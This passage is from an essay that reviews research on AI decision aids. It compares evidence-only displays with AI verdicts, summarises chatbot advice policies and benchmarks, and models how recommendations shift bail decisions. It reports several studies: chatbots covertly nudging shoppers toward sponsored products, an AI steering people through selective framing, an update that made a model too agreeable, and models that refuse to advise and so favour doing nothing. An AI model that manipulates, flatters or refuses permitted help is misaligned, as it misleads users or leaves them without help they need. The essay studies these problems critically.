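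However, using a model that is wrong half the time favors hiding its predictions. The figures in the table imply that showing the prediction would produce more correct answers than hiding it once the model was right more than about three quarters of the time. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a better model, and that everyone who departed from a wrong prediction would choose the right price.

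People got little from evidence they couldn't connect to an option. When Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers, those who saw unlabeled evidence often relied on their own ideas about houses instead.

Unlabeled evidence worked better in an earlier study where people could easily connect it to the answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fiber. In one version, people saw a fact such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" and had to work out the answer themselves. They later answered a new question on the same point without help, to test whether they had learned anything.

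The study measured improvement on a scale where 1 means a person corrected every earlier mistake. The 221 people who saw the fact alone improved by 0.42 on the questions with help, compared with 0.16 on questions without AI. On the later questions, they improved by 0.34, compared with 0.14. In a separate experiment with 251 people, a recommendation plus the same kind of fact also improved immediate answers (0.34 compared with 0.17), but people learned no more than they did without AI. Another 268 people gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation, and they also learned no more than they did without AI.

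This is some of the best evidence that a verdict can stop people from thinking about the reasons given for it. But the simulated AI was always right, so the study couldn't show what happens when the facts are misleading. People who enjoy effortful thinking also learned more from the facts alone than people who don't (0.39 compared with 0.26).

A milder approach is to delay the verdict. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analyzed data from 199 people who had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a substitute for that ingredient. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, others after waiting 30 seconds, and others only if they clicked a button.

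When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw it after a delay and 49% for those without AI. Across all questions, however, scores were 56% with the immediate suggestion, 57% with a delay and 42% without AI. The delays helped people catch errors, but they must also have led to fewer correct answers when the AI was right.

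Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how people decide. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people puzzles made of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants got no AI, some got a recommendation (alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives), and some got only the evidence to explore. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the amount of evidence people needed before answering "yes" did. The study measured this with

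$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the share of real themes a person spots, $F$ is the share of absent themes they wrongly report, and $Z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A higher $c$ means more caution. The baseline without AI was 1.16, which is quite cautious, since 0 would be neutral. The three kinds of recommendation lowered it by between 0.19 and 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which may be noise. That group also took much longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9 with a bare recommendation.

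Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", which seems slightly too strong. Very cautious people miss a lot, so lowering their threshold could be an improvement if misses are worse than false alarms. The more serious worry is that the software moves people's thresholds without their noticing.

### Clinicians with little time

Most of these participants were members of the public doing low-stakes tasks. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 clinicians from six American health systems on emergency cases. Each clinician listened to 12 simulated reports about injured children and decided under a time limit whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases came without AI, some with a display that organized the patient's information, and some with that display plus a recommendation, which was right three quarters of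 the time.

Information alone did not clearly improve clinicians' decisions. The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). With the recommendation added, the odds were 1.80 times as high as without AI (1.21 to 2.70). The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive, with an odds ratio of 1.44 in favor of the recommendation (0.96 to 2.14). Neither display changed how long clinicians took to decide.

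The details cast doubt on the conclusion that emergency doctors need a verdict. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each report, and for about a third of the decisions that came with one, the clinician had already moved on to the next case. Clinicians rarely switched to the right answer after seeing a correct recommendation (15 times in 306). When they settled on an answer before the report ended, they were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in those with information alone. The recommendation can't have caused most of that difference, since it wasn't on the screen yet. Chance may have played a large part.

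Other recent work with clinicians is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of removing a verdict. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney and pregnancy specialists valued the AI's explanations more than its risk prediction and inspected the patient's history themselves. Accuracy rose by ten percentage points among the eight kidney specialists with usable data, far too few to rule out chance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) took the opposite approach to evaluative AI, showing physicians the AI's answer first and then having them judge whether its cited sources supported it. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the AI when they shouldn't have.

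A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner has more time than a trauma team, so the emergency results may not apply to her. Even so, the experiments with clinicians give no good reason to think that information alone works better than information plus a recommendation.

### Evidence or verdict when checking an AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed comparison of displays. The team asked people recruited online to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker assessed the same 1,918 sentences by splitting each into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

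The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a person without help was right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of several people. A system built on selective prediction would hand these sentences over to people.

To test whether the AI could still help people with the cases it handled badly, the team compared ten conditions, with about 72 different people in each. The table separates the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant change from working without help.

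| What people saw | Human accuracy when the AI was right | Human accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
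| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse |
| All of these plus confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with selected quotations significantly raised accuracy across the 280 sentences, to 73.3%. The fullest displays produced no significant gain overall because they helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. People still relied too much on the AI when shown its confidence, which was low on all of these sentences.

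Raw search results helped little, so the AI's selection of quotations was useful. One likely reason is that a quotation can be informative even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues point out that they classed a case as wrong whenever the AI's final verdict was wrong, although the evidence behind it may have been sound. The result therefore shows that people can manage when a bad verdict is withheld, but not that they can resist bad evidence.

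The best combination used the AI's verdict on sentences where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people who were shown quotations on the rest. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% for people without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the people shown quotations had taken part in earlier rounds, though, so practice may explain part of the gain.

The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, people without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the hard sentences, and the fullest display, which gave the verdict with its reasoning and confidence, reduced it. Information-only support may therefore be most useful to beginners, though it appeared harmless to people with more practice. Jain and colleagues give only an average speed across all ten conditions, about 14 sentences an hour, so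 it is unclear how much effort each display took.

More recent studies of people checking AI answers support this. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people worked faster with either retrieved passages or an AI-written explanation than with the whole source document. But the explanations made them rely on the AI more and spot fewer of its errors. For complicated checks, reading the whole document may still be more accurate. In fact-checking, people also seem to ignore evidence less than Miller feared. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, summarized in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none, even though the AI's verdict was on the screen.

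### What people prefer

When Miller described Bluster and Prudence in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Research on human advisers has found a similar preference. *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?* (Dalal and Bonaccio, 2010) compared reactions to social support and to four kinds of advice: which option to choose, which to avoid, information about the options, and how to go about deciding. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people generally wanted information about the options and welcomed "go for option X" only in specific circumstances, such as when they had asked an expert for it. Dalal and Bonaccio said advisers should give information along with their recommendations, not instead of them.

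People who have used both kinds of software are less keen on Prudence. The trauma clinicians most often ranked information plus a recommendation first, although only its lead over having no AI was statistically significant. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated delayed suggestions, which made them think first, as more complex than immediate ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They rated the mental demand of the two as nearly identical (2.84 and 2.86), and that of the task without AI as clearly higher (3.66).

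These ratings are a poor guide to which design produces better decisions. Buçinca and colleagues found that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least when the AI was wrong. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that whether people preferred advice from a human or an algorithm did not predict whether or how they used the advice. A hospital that chose between two tools by asking its doctors which they liked could easily pick the one that leads to more mistakes.

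### Steering without a verdict

The main objection to information-only support is that whoever chooses the facts can still steer the decision, and in a way that is harder to contest. A doctor who sees "start apixaban" on the screen can disagree with it. But if the screen lists true statements about bleeding and leaves out the 295-falls estimate, she has nothing on the screen to reject. She would have to know already what was missing or look for it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) draws on communication scholar Robert Entman's framing theory, in which a message can influence people through what it emphasizes as well as through its factual claims.

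A surgical resident in the trauma study worried that the information display could emphasize the wrong thing. Another resident expected the same display to be "pretty objective". If most doctors agree with the second resident, they will check a slanted display less carefully than they would a recommendation.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats the choice of which facts to show as a form of persuasion and models two kinds of reader. A naive reader takes the facts at face value, while a sophisticated reader accounts for how the algorithm chose them. Suppose a tool shows a doctor three facts about a patient, all of them about bleeding. A naive doctor concludes that treatment is dangerous. A sophisticated doctor who knows that the tool always shows the three largest risks of treatment learns much less from seeing three risks, but she can make that correction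 only if someone has told her the rule.

In the house-price experiment, the evidence clearly steered participants, though not by design. For one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the correct answer was high. The screen showed no recommendation, but anyone who added up the weights could work out the model's prediction, so the display contained an implicit recommendation. More generally, people who saw only evidence still agreed with 53% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Some of that agreement must come from mistakes people would have made anyway, but how much is unknown because Le and colleagues had no group without AI.

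Experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing deliberate persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot nudged shoppers towards sponsored products. Shoppers detected the bias with only about 18% accuracy, which fell to 9.5% when the researchers told the model to conceal its intent. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested an AI that argued for a preset ranking by making selective comparisons and framing the criteria. Tailoring the arguments to each person's context changed decisions more, but didn't change how trustworthy or competent people thought the AI was. These results show that a user's trust in a tool is poor evidence that it hasn't steered her, though both systems pushed for an outcome in conversation, which goes well beyond listing evidence.

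Defenders of information-only support have several replies. Miller proposes showing the evidence for and against every option and letting the person choose which options to examine. This prevents the crudest kind of one-sidedness, but the developer still decides what counts as evidence and which options to filter out. This approach also led everyone to the wrong price for the house discussed earlier.

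*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) suggests treating a ranking of hypotheses as the system's "preferences" and not as a final decision. The software would show which evidence supports or attacks each hypothesis. A doctor could then dispute a particular link, such as the one between falls and dangerous bleeding, but not a link that the software had left out.

A more practical reply is to make the evidence easy to check. Participants in the study by Jain and colleagues saw word-for-word quotations with web addresses and could do their own research. When the AI's verdict was wrong, its quotations did not make participants less accurate. This is probably the best experimental evidence against the objection, but the AI was a fact-checker whose task was to find the truth, and it had no incentive to mislead anyone.

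A proper test would give people equally slanted material with and without a verdict, and see which group noticed the slant more often. None of these experiments did that. It's quite possible that the verdict would help a doctor notice the slant, because it would show which way the software leans and so what to look for in the list. If so, a maker who removed the verdict but kept a slanted selection of facts would make the tool harder to challenge.

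## Chatbots that decline to tell people what to do

The tools described so far each help with one kind of task. A general chatbot has to respond to whatever people ask, including whether to leave a partner, stop a medicine or support a tax rise. Its maker can't design a separate display for each question, so the maker writes general rules about when the model should give an opinion and trains the model to follow them. Those rules are based less on uncertainty than on the idea that some choices belong to the user, and they conflict with one another. There is better evidence about how chatbots reply than about what people do next.

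### OpenAI's rules

According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer to someone who asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" It should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons, which the company calls "guiding—not deciding". OpenAI also admitted there that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable. This may partly explain the caution, since a model that tells people what they want to hear gives poor advice about their relationships.

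The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains fuller rules. Each rule has a level of authority that determines who can override it.

| Question | Default reply | Who can override the default |
|---|---|---|
| A personal decision, such as a breakup | Help the user think without deciding for them | Nobody |
| Legal, medical or financial advice | Give information but no definitive advice, with a short disclaimer or a referral to a professional | The developer of an app, but not its user |
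| A moral or political controversy | Set out the context and the main views without taking a stance | The developer or the user |

A user can have the model argue that cities should limit buildings to three stories, but on a literal reading she can't get it to tell her whether to leave her boyfriend, even if she asks directly. This slightly odd result is probably an accident of drafting. The passage on personal decisions is in a section about protecting people's ties to the wider world, and OpenAI made that whole section impossible to override.

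None of these rules requires a model to stay silent. Suppose a user asks whether to buy stock in a company called Acme. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model replies only that it isn't a licensed adviser and that the answer depends on the user's goals. In the approved reply, the model also declines to give direct advice, but it offers to look up analysts' reports and make the case for and against buying. It adds that broad index funds serve most people better than individual stocks. Many users would take that as advice not to buy Acme, so the reply contains an implicit recommendation.

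OpenAI approves a similar answer to a question about dizziness on standing up. The model names a typical cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and mentions that standing up slowly may help. The answer OpenAI rejects is a flat diagnosis. The two answers differ in how certain they sound and how much help they offer, but they give the same cause.

A chatbot can steer users even by asking a question. In the approved reply about the breakup, the model tells the user that only they can decide, then asks when things started to change and what felt different. These questions are reasonable, since the user has just written that they may not like their boyfriend anymore, but they prompt the user to look for signs of decline, which a question about what still works would not do.

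Other rules in the same edition favor speaking up. OpenAI wants its models to be willing to disagree with users and challenge their thinking. It treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a kind of lying. It also describes refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda", because refusal favors the status quo. If a user's messages about her partner described a pattern of threats, a model that didn't mention the pattern would avoid deciding for her, but it would withhold something she needs to know.

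The model could reconcile these rules by sharing its predictions and withholding only the recommendation. This works when the facts leave the choice open. But when the model predicts that the partner is dangerous, withholding the recommendation seems to achieve little.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The new edition lists human agency among five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Objectivity remains a default that users can explicitly switch off, but a model shouldn't drop it based on a guess about what they want to hear.

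Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes. A model that seeks immediate approval or follows instructions only literally fails people where they most need its abilities, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one they have already made.

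This lets a model raise things the user has overlooked, which goes further than asking neutral questions. It is less clear whether the model may add "I would stay". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A model trained that way is presumably freer to offer an opinion when a good adviser would, but its users may find it harder to predict when it will.

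### Whether to leave a secure job

Suppose a 45-year-old accountant who works for a city council asks a chatbot whether to take a job at a small software company. The new job pays more and sounds more interesting. However, the company has enough money for only about a year, and she has savings for six months. The chatbot could reply in several ways:

- **Refusal:** it can't advise on career decisions, and she should see a career counselor.
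- **Questions only:** it asks what she dislikes about her present job, how long she could manage without a salary, and whether the council would take her back.
- **Balanced considerations:** it lists the pay and the interesting work on one side and the pension and security on the other, and leaves her to choose.
- **A view with reasons:** it leans towards staying, because it puts the chance of losing the new job early at about 30% and she has little to fall back on. It adds that the 30% is a rough guess and that firm evidence of new funding would change its answer.

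When the chatbot declines, the user has to make the whole judgment herself, with almost nothing to base it on. Like the doctor who reads "this decision is yours", she can't tell why the chatbot declined.

The questions also leave her to predict and weigh the outcomes, but she can learn from them which facts matter. That is more valuable if it had never occurred to her that the council might hold her job open than if she has been thinking about the move for months. Sturgeon and colleagues, whose benchmark rewards chatbots for asking clarifying questions when a request leaves out something crucial, concede that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on stated or unstated assumptions.

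The balanced list saves her more work, because the chatbot has found the considerations for her. But she still has to judge how likely and how important each one is, and a list is bad at conveying either. For example, "The company might fail" takes up one line whether the chance is 3% or 60%.

The view includes a prediction and a recommendation, and she can challenge them separately. She can test the 30% by asking the company about its funding. She can reject the recommendation because she minds risk less than the chatbot assumed. The threshold from the blood-thinner case shows how the two fit together. Let $p$ be the chance that the new job ends early, and suppose that leaving and then losing the job would be $k$ times as bad as staying and missing a job that would have worked out. Leaving has an expected cost of $p \cdot k$ and staying one of $1-p$, so she should leave when

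$$k < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At 30% the break-even value is about 2.3, so she should go if losing the new job would be twice as bad as missing out on a good one, and stay if it would be three times as bad. The chatbot's guess matters a lot too, because the break-even value rises to 4 at 20% and falls to 1 at 50%.

A chatbot could explain this reasoning to her in ordinary words and ask her to compare the two regrets, which only she can do. Her answer would also help her see whether more research is worthwhile. If her $k$ is between 1 and 4, better information about the company could settle the question, but if it is 10, she should probably stay whatever she finds out. If the chatbot only said "I'd stay", it would be choosing a value of $k$ for her and hiding this reasoning.

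The danger is that she will follow the verdict and skip the reasons, as many people did in the experiments on houses and meals. This may be especially likely if she is tired of thinking about the decision.

By analogy with the Acme example, OpenAI's October 2025 rules exclude the refusal and allow the questions and the list. It is less clear whether they allow the reasoned view. In OpenAI's example of a bad reply about a breakup, the model tells the user that asking the question shows that the relationship is over. Almost anyone would reject that reply, so the example gives little guidance on whether a model may offer a careful opinion that the user can check.

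### How chatbots behave

Written rules are only a rough guide to behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect them. Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated requests. They scored six behaviors: deferring important decisions (they give quitting a job as an example), asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. An evaluator model marked each reply out of 10, deducting points for faults listed in a rubric. To check the marking, they compared scores from four leading models and, for some replies, from 468 people.

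Support for agency was low to moderate and varied widely between companies and behaviors. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In the tests for that behavior, the simulated user has an unusual value, such as a preference involving palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores badly if it steers the user towards the benefit. A chatbot can therefore support agency well overall and still press people towards the conventional choice. It might tell the accountant that the decision is hers while treating her pension as more important than she does.

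Sturgeon and colleagues added the pleas about stress and the like to the deferral test only because, in early trials without them, the models consistently handed decisions back to the user. Models may thus defer fairly reliably when someone asks plainly, but people facing a hard choice often mention that they are stressed.

A high score on this test doesn't prove that a reply was good, because the user might have done better with an answer. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about what supports agency, and discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard. Some of the tested models are now old, including Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. Newer models won't necessarily score higher, since more capable models did not consistently do better on the six behaviors.

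*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving method to analyze 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", which includes cases where the AI takes over judgments that the user should be making. Severe forms occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, where OpenAI's rules call for the most restraint.

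In some of these conversations, Claude passed definitive moral judgments on third parties or wrote complete personal messages on matters of value, which users appear to have used word for word. Someone who sends such a message still makes the final decision, but has done little of the thinking about what to tell a partner or a parent.

A rate below one in a thousand is reassuring for any single conversation, but a service handling 10 million conversations a day could have up to 10,000 with severe disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time. However, they did not measure actual harm. Someone who asked Claude to write a difficult message may have been glad of it and unharmed, while someone else may have followed bad advice without mentioning it in the chat.

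Users gave higher approval ratings to the interactions with more disempowerment potential. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues also rated refusals poorly, so training on such ratings would probably encourage chatbots to give verdicts as well as guesses. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback after the overly agreeable update and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, in addition to whether people liked an answer at the time.

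The ratings don't show that verdicts are bad for people, though. Users may approve of a clear answer because it helped them. Sharma and colleagues suggest only a possible tension between what people like in the short term and what empowers them in the long term. To establish that this tension exists, researchers would have to compare how people fared after different replies to the same question.

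### What people do after a refusal

Someone who doesn't get an answer might ask again, go elsewhere, give up, or make a better decision without it. None of these studies has the outcome data to show how often each happens. Sturgeon and colleagues used simulated users, who don't face the consequences of a decision. Nahar and colleagues had participants rate prepared replies. Sharma and colleagues analyzed conversations, which usually end before the decision has had its effects.

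Asking again would be the easiest to study because it leaves a record in the chat. It could also undermine the purpose of declining. If a chatbot makes a recommendation on the third request, persistent users will get one while everyone else gets a list, regardless of who needs the help more. If the accountant gets a recommendation by asking what "a sensible person" would do in her place, the rule has only delayed her by a minute.

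Going elsewhere could help the accountant or leave her worse off. She might call someone who works at the software company and find out things she couldn't learn from a chatbot. She might also switch to a less careful chatbot and get a confident verdict.

Giving up is the hardest to detect, because if she does nothing she keeps her present job, just as she would if she had decided to stay. A refusal therefore favors whichever option requires no action, so it isn't neutral. OpenAI raises the same worry about refusing to discuss polarizing topics, and it applies at least as strongly to personal decisions. Someone in an unhappy marriage or an unsafe job may be asking because doing nothing is so easy.

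People who don't get a verdict may think harder and choose better. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomized trials of agency-supporting behaviors, which could test this. A useful trial would give people facing a real decision one of the four replies to the accountant. Researchers would ask them months later what they did, how they felt about it and whether they had understood their options, because satisfaction at the end of the chat would be a poor substitute for those answers.

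### Political questions and voting

The case for withholding a recommendation is stronger in elections. Bad career advice mostly harms one household, but a popular chatbot that favored a candidate could push many votes in the same direction. OpenAI focuses on the individual instead, arguing that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy. It says its models should set out both sides of a question such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. By the same logic, a voter who asked which candidate to choose would get a description of the candidates' positions but no recommendation.

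This neutrality has exceptions. Models should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. If a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, one of the replies that OpenAI approves has the model toss an imaginary coin and answer "YES". This arbitrary answer is harmless as a joke, but it would be a poor way to treat a voter who really didn't know what to do.

App developers can also replace the neutral default. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model tells the user that it doesn't believe in the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and it restricts such changes more tightly where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT. People who are used to neutral chatbots may be less likely to suspect that a developer has told one to take a side.

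None of the studies above tested whether neutral replies help people vote for the candidates closest to their own views or leave some people too confused to vote. A summary of the candidates' positions can also favor one of them through its order and emphasis, as can the evidence lists in information-only tools. Voters who know the least about politics need such a summary most, and they are also the least able to notice if it is slanted.

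A chatbot could instead ask a voter for her views on several issues and show which candidates share them. The result would be an implicit recommendation based on her values, though the chatbot's maker would still influence it by choosing the issues.

### People with no other adviser

The doctor with the 84-year-old patient can manage without a recommendation because she has her training, her colleagues and the patient in front of her. The patient's son, asking a chatbot the same question late at night, may be with his mother but have no medical training and no colleagues to consult.

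OpenAI often seems to assume that another adviser is available. In an August 2025 example from OpenAI, ChatGPT explains lab results so that the user can ask their doctor better questions. When it introduced GPT-5, now an older model, OpenAI likewise presented ChatGPT as a partner in understanding results and not a replacement for a medical professional. This is sensible for people who can get and afford an appointment, but a referral may help others little more than a refusal would.

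OpenAI does recognize the problem in conversations about suicide. It rejects a reply in which the model says it isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a hotline number. The approved reply also includes crisis lines, but it first responds to what the user has said.

Under Chow's rule for when to abstain, it can be right to answer one user and decline to answer another who asks the same question, because abstaining does more harm when the user is likely to get it wrong alone. In an invented example, the user asks whether a symptom needs attention today. Without help, a doctor would be wrong 15% of the time and a member of the public 45%. If an error is equally bad whoever makes it, the chatbot should advise the doctor only when it is at least 85% sure, but the member of the public when it is at least 55% sure. A chatbot that is 75% sure should therefore abstain if the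 doctor asks and answer if the member of the public does.

That calculation ignores the fact that a doctor is better able to notice a bad answer. A member of the public may have nobody to check with, so wrong advice is more likely to cause harm, which pushes the threshold back up. Which effect is larger depends on the advice. Telling someone to get a symptom checked today does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary, but telling someone to stop a blood thinner could kill them. It makes sense for a chatbot to be much readier to give the first kind of advice than the second.

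A chatbot often can't tell who is asking, and legal risk gives its maker another reason to send everyone the same cautious reply. Context can help. According to Newsroom America, the 2026 edition of OpenAI's rules includes guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what people intend. Someone who has mentioned waiting three weeks for an appointment should get a fuller answer than someone seeing a doctor tomorrow. If the user hasn't mentioned anything like this, the chatbot could ask whether they have anyone else to turn to before referring them to a professional.

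## How a recommendation changes the cost of being wrong

Judges and doctors have to answer to others for their decisions, while people who ask a chatbot about their own lives mostly answer only to themselves. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime, she can expect more criticism if an algorithm had advised her to detain him, and less if it had advised her to release him. A recommendation can change her decision even when it gives her no new information, because it changes how much criticism she would face for a mistake. Withholding the recommendation also changes how much criticism she would face, sometimes for the worse.

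### A threshold that moves

McLaughlin and Spiess build this idea into the threshold formula from the blood-thinner case. In a bail hearing, the safe action is to detain the defendant and the risky action is to release him. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble costs $c_I$, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court costs $c_{II}$. If the judge releases a defendant against advice and it turns out badly, she expects to pay a penalty of $\Delta_{II}$ on top. If she needlessly detains someone against advice, the penalty is $\Delta_I$. The highest risk at which she will release a defendant is then

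$$p_{\text{no advice}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II}}, \quad p_{\text{advice to detain}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}, \quad p_{\text{advice to release}} = \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + \Delta_I + c_{II}}$$

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrongful detention and 3 for a wrongful release. The penalty for going against advice is 1 for a wrongful detention and 4 for a wrongful release.

| The algorithm's advice | Cost of a wrongful detention | Cost of a wrongful release | She releases up to a risk of |
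|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Detain | 1 | 7 | 12.5% |
| Release | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Suppose the judge puts a defendant's risk at 20%, after taking into account anything the advice tells her. Without a recommendation, releasing him has an expected cost of 0.6 and detaining him has one of 0.8, so she releases him. If the algorithm recommends detention, the penalty raises her expected cost of releasing him to 1.4, so she detains him. This is a worse decision, because she still thinks his risk is 20% and the expected costs for everyone else are still 0.6 and 0.8.

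McLaughlin and Spiess give practical reasons to expect such penalties. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that she followed accepted practice, which is harder if she overrode a recommendation. A manager can defend a bad hire more easily if every indicator was favorable. Another explanation, loss aversion, is psychological. People may compare the outcome with what would have happened if they had followed the advice, and mind a shortfall more than they enjoy an equal gain.

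The two penalties are probably unequal. When a judge jails a harmless defendant, nobody sees how he would have behaved if released, so her mistake usually stays hidden. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but she is unlikely to face a lawsuit. Advice to be cautious therefore probably distorts decisions more than advice to take a risk.

Disagreeing with an algorithm can be burdensome even when the person turns out to be right, for example if she has to write a justification. In the main model, a judge who is certain that a defendant is harmless will release him whatever the advice, because she expects no mistake and so no penalty. But if overriding advice to detain him is enough trouble in itself, she might detain him anyway.

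### When a score is better withheld

In this model, a recommendation can be worse than none. If the penalty is large and the judge knows a lot that the algorithm doesn't, she will follow weak advice and waste what she knows. The "don't know" output that McLaughlin and Spiess favor would carry no penalty. They prove that with this option there is always some way of giving advice that does at least as well, on average, as the judge alone or the algorithm alone.

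They extend the argument to scores that work as implicit recommendations. In one example, the judge and the algorithm each have one clue about a defendant. Each clue is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the true risk is the average of the two. Both kinds of error cost 1, so the judge should release anyone with a risk of up to 50%. The algorithm's score is its best estimate of the risk based on its clue alone, and it ranges from 25% to 75%.

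Now suppose the judge treats any score above 50% as advice to detain, and expects a penalty of 2 if she releases someone against that advice and is wrong. Her threshold for detaining defendants with scores above 50% falls to 25%. The algorithm's clue alone is enough to put their true risk above that threshold, so she detains all of them, whatever her own clue is.

| What the judge sees | Mistakes per 10,000 defendants, no penalty | Mistakes per 10,000 defendants, penalty of 2 |
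|---|---|---|
| No scores | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| Every score | 3,333 | 3,542 |
| Only scores below 40% or above 60% | 3,360 | 3,405 |

Hiding the middling scores leads a judge who feels no pressure to make 27 more mistakes, because she has less information, but a judge who does feel pressure makes 137 fewer. A score of 52% is very weak evidence about the defendant but still exposes the judge under pressure to the full penalty, so she is better off not seeing it.

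This result requires that the judge have useful information of her own and agree with the tool's designer on how bad each error is. She must also understand that a missing score means a middling risk, and feel no pressure either way when she does get a score. The clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" seem not to have met all of these conditions, since they missed more of the treatments that patients needed.

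For withholding to help, the pressure also has to jump at some point on the scale. In another version of McLaughlin and Spiess's example, the penalties change gradually with the score, so the pressures to detain and to release nearly cancel out at around 50%. Hiding middling scores then does more harm than good, because those scores hardly distorted decisions. Withholding is therefore more promising for tools that sort people into categories such as "high risk" than for tools that show only a number.

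A designer can't easily measure how much blame a judge expects. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) avoid having to measure it by comparing the choices people make with a recommendation to the choices they make when the algorithm sends none. A recommendation is worth sending only if people choose better with it than without it, whatever the reason. They tried the approach in an online experiment that simulated hiring, and argue that it can help explain why some recommendation algorithms did better than others. But the participants had no employer to answer to, so real managers may respond more strongly to the same advice.

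### Kentucky's bail law

To isolate the effect of a recommendation outside the laboratory, a researcher needs decision-makers who already have the prediction. Albright found such a case in Kentucky, described in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). After an arrest, a court officer there added up points for things like earlier convictions and missed court dates. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points and decided within a few minutes.

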